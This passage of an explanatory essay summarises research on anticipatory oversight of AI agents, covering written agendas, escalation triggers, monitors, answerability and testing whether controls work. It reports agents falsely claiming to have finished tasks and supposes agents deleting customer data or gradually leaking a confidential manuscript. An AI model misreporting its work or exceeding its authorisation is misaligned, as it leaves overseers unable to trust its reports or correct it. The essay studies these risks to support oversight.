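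The person reviewing a decision also needs enough time to consider it. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking a target's sex is not exercising meaningful judgement about the target.

### When waiting is dangerous

A machine has a safe waiting state if stopping would not itself cause harm. An agent that has not yet deleted a database can wait safely, but a car at motorway speed cannot simply stop, and neither can an agent that has moved half of a hospital's records to a new system and switched off the old one.

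Designers can sometimes create a safe waiting state, for example by keeping the old records available until the move is complete. Where they can't, people have to exercise control at other times, which Baum and colleagues call *anticipatory oversight*. They start from the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided supervision into planning a task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. The more a machine does by itself, the harder it is to monitor, so people have to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

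The person who sets an agent to work, whom they call the principal, first writes a *normative agenda* with four kinds of content:

- *Purposes* are what the agent should achieve, and which goals take priority.
- *Authorisation boundaries* are the actions, tools and data it may or may not use.
- *Considerations* are the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case.
- *Escalation triggers* are the conditions for handing a decision back to a person, such as high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a gradual drift across many actions.

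Drift is the hardest of these conditions to notice. The agent that handles a research leader's correspondence might forward an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen such messages, each defensible, a confidential paper is circulating widely. A limit on total recipients could prevent this, but a reviewer who approved each message separately might not.

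A rule for when a machine should refer a decision to a person is no use if the person cannot respond in time. A machine that cannot wait safely therefore also needs a default action. For example, a car might brake immediately for an obstacle, but slow down and pull over if its driver doesn't answer a less urgent request.

A written agenda also has to affect what the agent does. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this, and think all three are needed. Developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build limits into its decision-making, or surround it with outside barriers, such as restricted accounts and monitors that cut it off. For very fast machines, the outside barriers seem the most important, because nobody will have time to correct an agent whose training fails.

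Afterwards, the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues insist that the person inspecting the records must be able to understand them, so even many justifications in a machine-only format would not be enough. Revisions must also reach the agent promptly. Otherwise, the next inspection may show the effects of rules the principal has already changed.

Inspection helps only if people look beyond the last accident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems might send mistaken orders, and one of them did so ten months later.

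### Who answers when a part fails

Baum and colleagues link each part of this process to someone who must answer if it fails. The table has additional examples.

| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The principal wrote an incomplete or unsuitable agenda | Nobody told a selling program to stop if prices collapsed | The principal |
| The system could not represent the agenda properly | The principal wrote an exception, but the software accepts only simple rules | The provider |
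| The agent did not follow the agenda | The agent used a tool that its rules put off limits | The provider |
| Nobody inspected the results properly | The principal never opened the logs | The principal, or the provider if the system made the logs unreadable |
| Nothing went wrong, but harm followed | A confidential draft leaked in a way that nobody could have foreseen | The principal, without blame |

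The last row is an example of strict answerability. More than one row can apply to the same harm, so blaming an unreliable agent does not excuse a principal who never checked its work.

People will often dispute the boundaries between the rows. Suppose a principal tells an agent to "be careful with customer data" and the agent deletes some of it. The provider can say that the instruction was too vague, and the principal can say that any sensible agent would have understood it. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulation before using it. The results could help settle such disputes by showing what each side knew about how the agent read the instruction.

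The scheme also only partly fits the flash crash. The fund's program sold regardless of price because its instructions did not mention price, so the fund would be responsible for a poor agenda. But the crash also depended on how many other firms' programs reacted. Baum and colleagues deal with a single principal and leave such interactions for later work. A trading halt by the exchange fills some of this gap, since it limits what all the programs do together even if no trader has thought about the others.

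### The duty not to deploy

Baum and colleagues' duty to delay deployment applies to any high-risk agent that nobody can oversee in these ways, and they doubt that existing agents meet their demands. They cite a study of agents in live use that found 11 types of failure, including agents reporting that they had finished tasks when they had not. This failure is especially damaging here because a principal who relies on an agent's own reports would learn nothing from inspecting them. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the EU's AI Act.

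But delaying a useful machine may also harm people. Suppose an automatic braking system would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause two. Delaying it for a year to eliminate those two would result in 98 more deaths overall. A strict duty not to deploy would be hard to defend here. Baum and colleagues, however, have in mind agents that carry out long and varied tasks, and the benefits and harms of such agents are much harder to measure than those of a brake.

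Delaying deployment is also a pause, so a similar test applies. The delay is worthwhile if the machine may well have a serious fault, somebody is likely to find it in the extra time, and people can manage without the machine meanwhile. A company that delays its launch for six months but tests nothing gains very little.

Limiting what a machine can do often avoids the choice between letting it act alone and making it wait for a person. A company that can't predict what its coding agent might delete could let the agent write and test software but give it no access to live data. This would be less convenient, and an engineer might occasionally have to delete data by hand.

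### The illusion of control

The most obvious objection to anticipatory oversight is that a company could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file reports without having any real control over its machine. Baum and colleagues reply that their demands make such an empty exercise easier to recognise, but admit that nothing in their account rules it out.

This can happen even when people act in good faith, as it did at Knight. The company had written procedures for reviewing its controls, and staff carried out the reviews, but they disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. The reviews did not cover the possibility that the system that sent orders might malfunction. In March 2012, less than five months before the disaster, the chief executive signed a certificate that was supposed to confirm that the controls complied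 with the rules. It confirmed only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, and the executive did not notice the difference.

The best reply to the objection is to test the controls. An engineer can change a rule and check that the agent's behaviour changes with it, or tell the agent in a test environment to do something forbidden and see whether the barriers stop it. An auditor can check whether past inspections led to any new rules. If two years of inspections have changed nothing, either the original rules needed no changes or nobody was reading the logs carefully.

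Reviewers need testing as well. A company could slip ten harmless fake mistakes a month into the requests its engineers review and count how many they catch. This would give the engineers a reason to stay alert and replace the invented *c* in the pause test with a measured one. If they catch only two of the ten, the company knows that its pauses protect customers much less than it thought.
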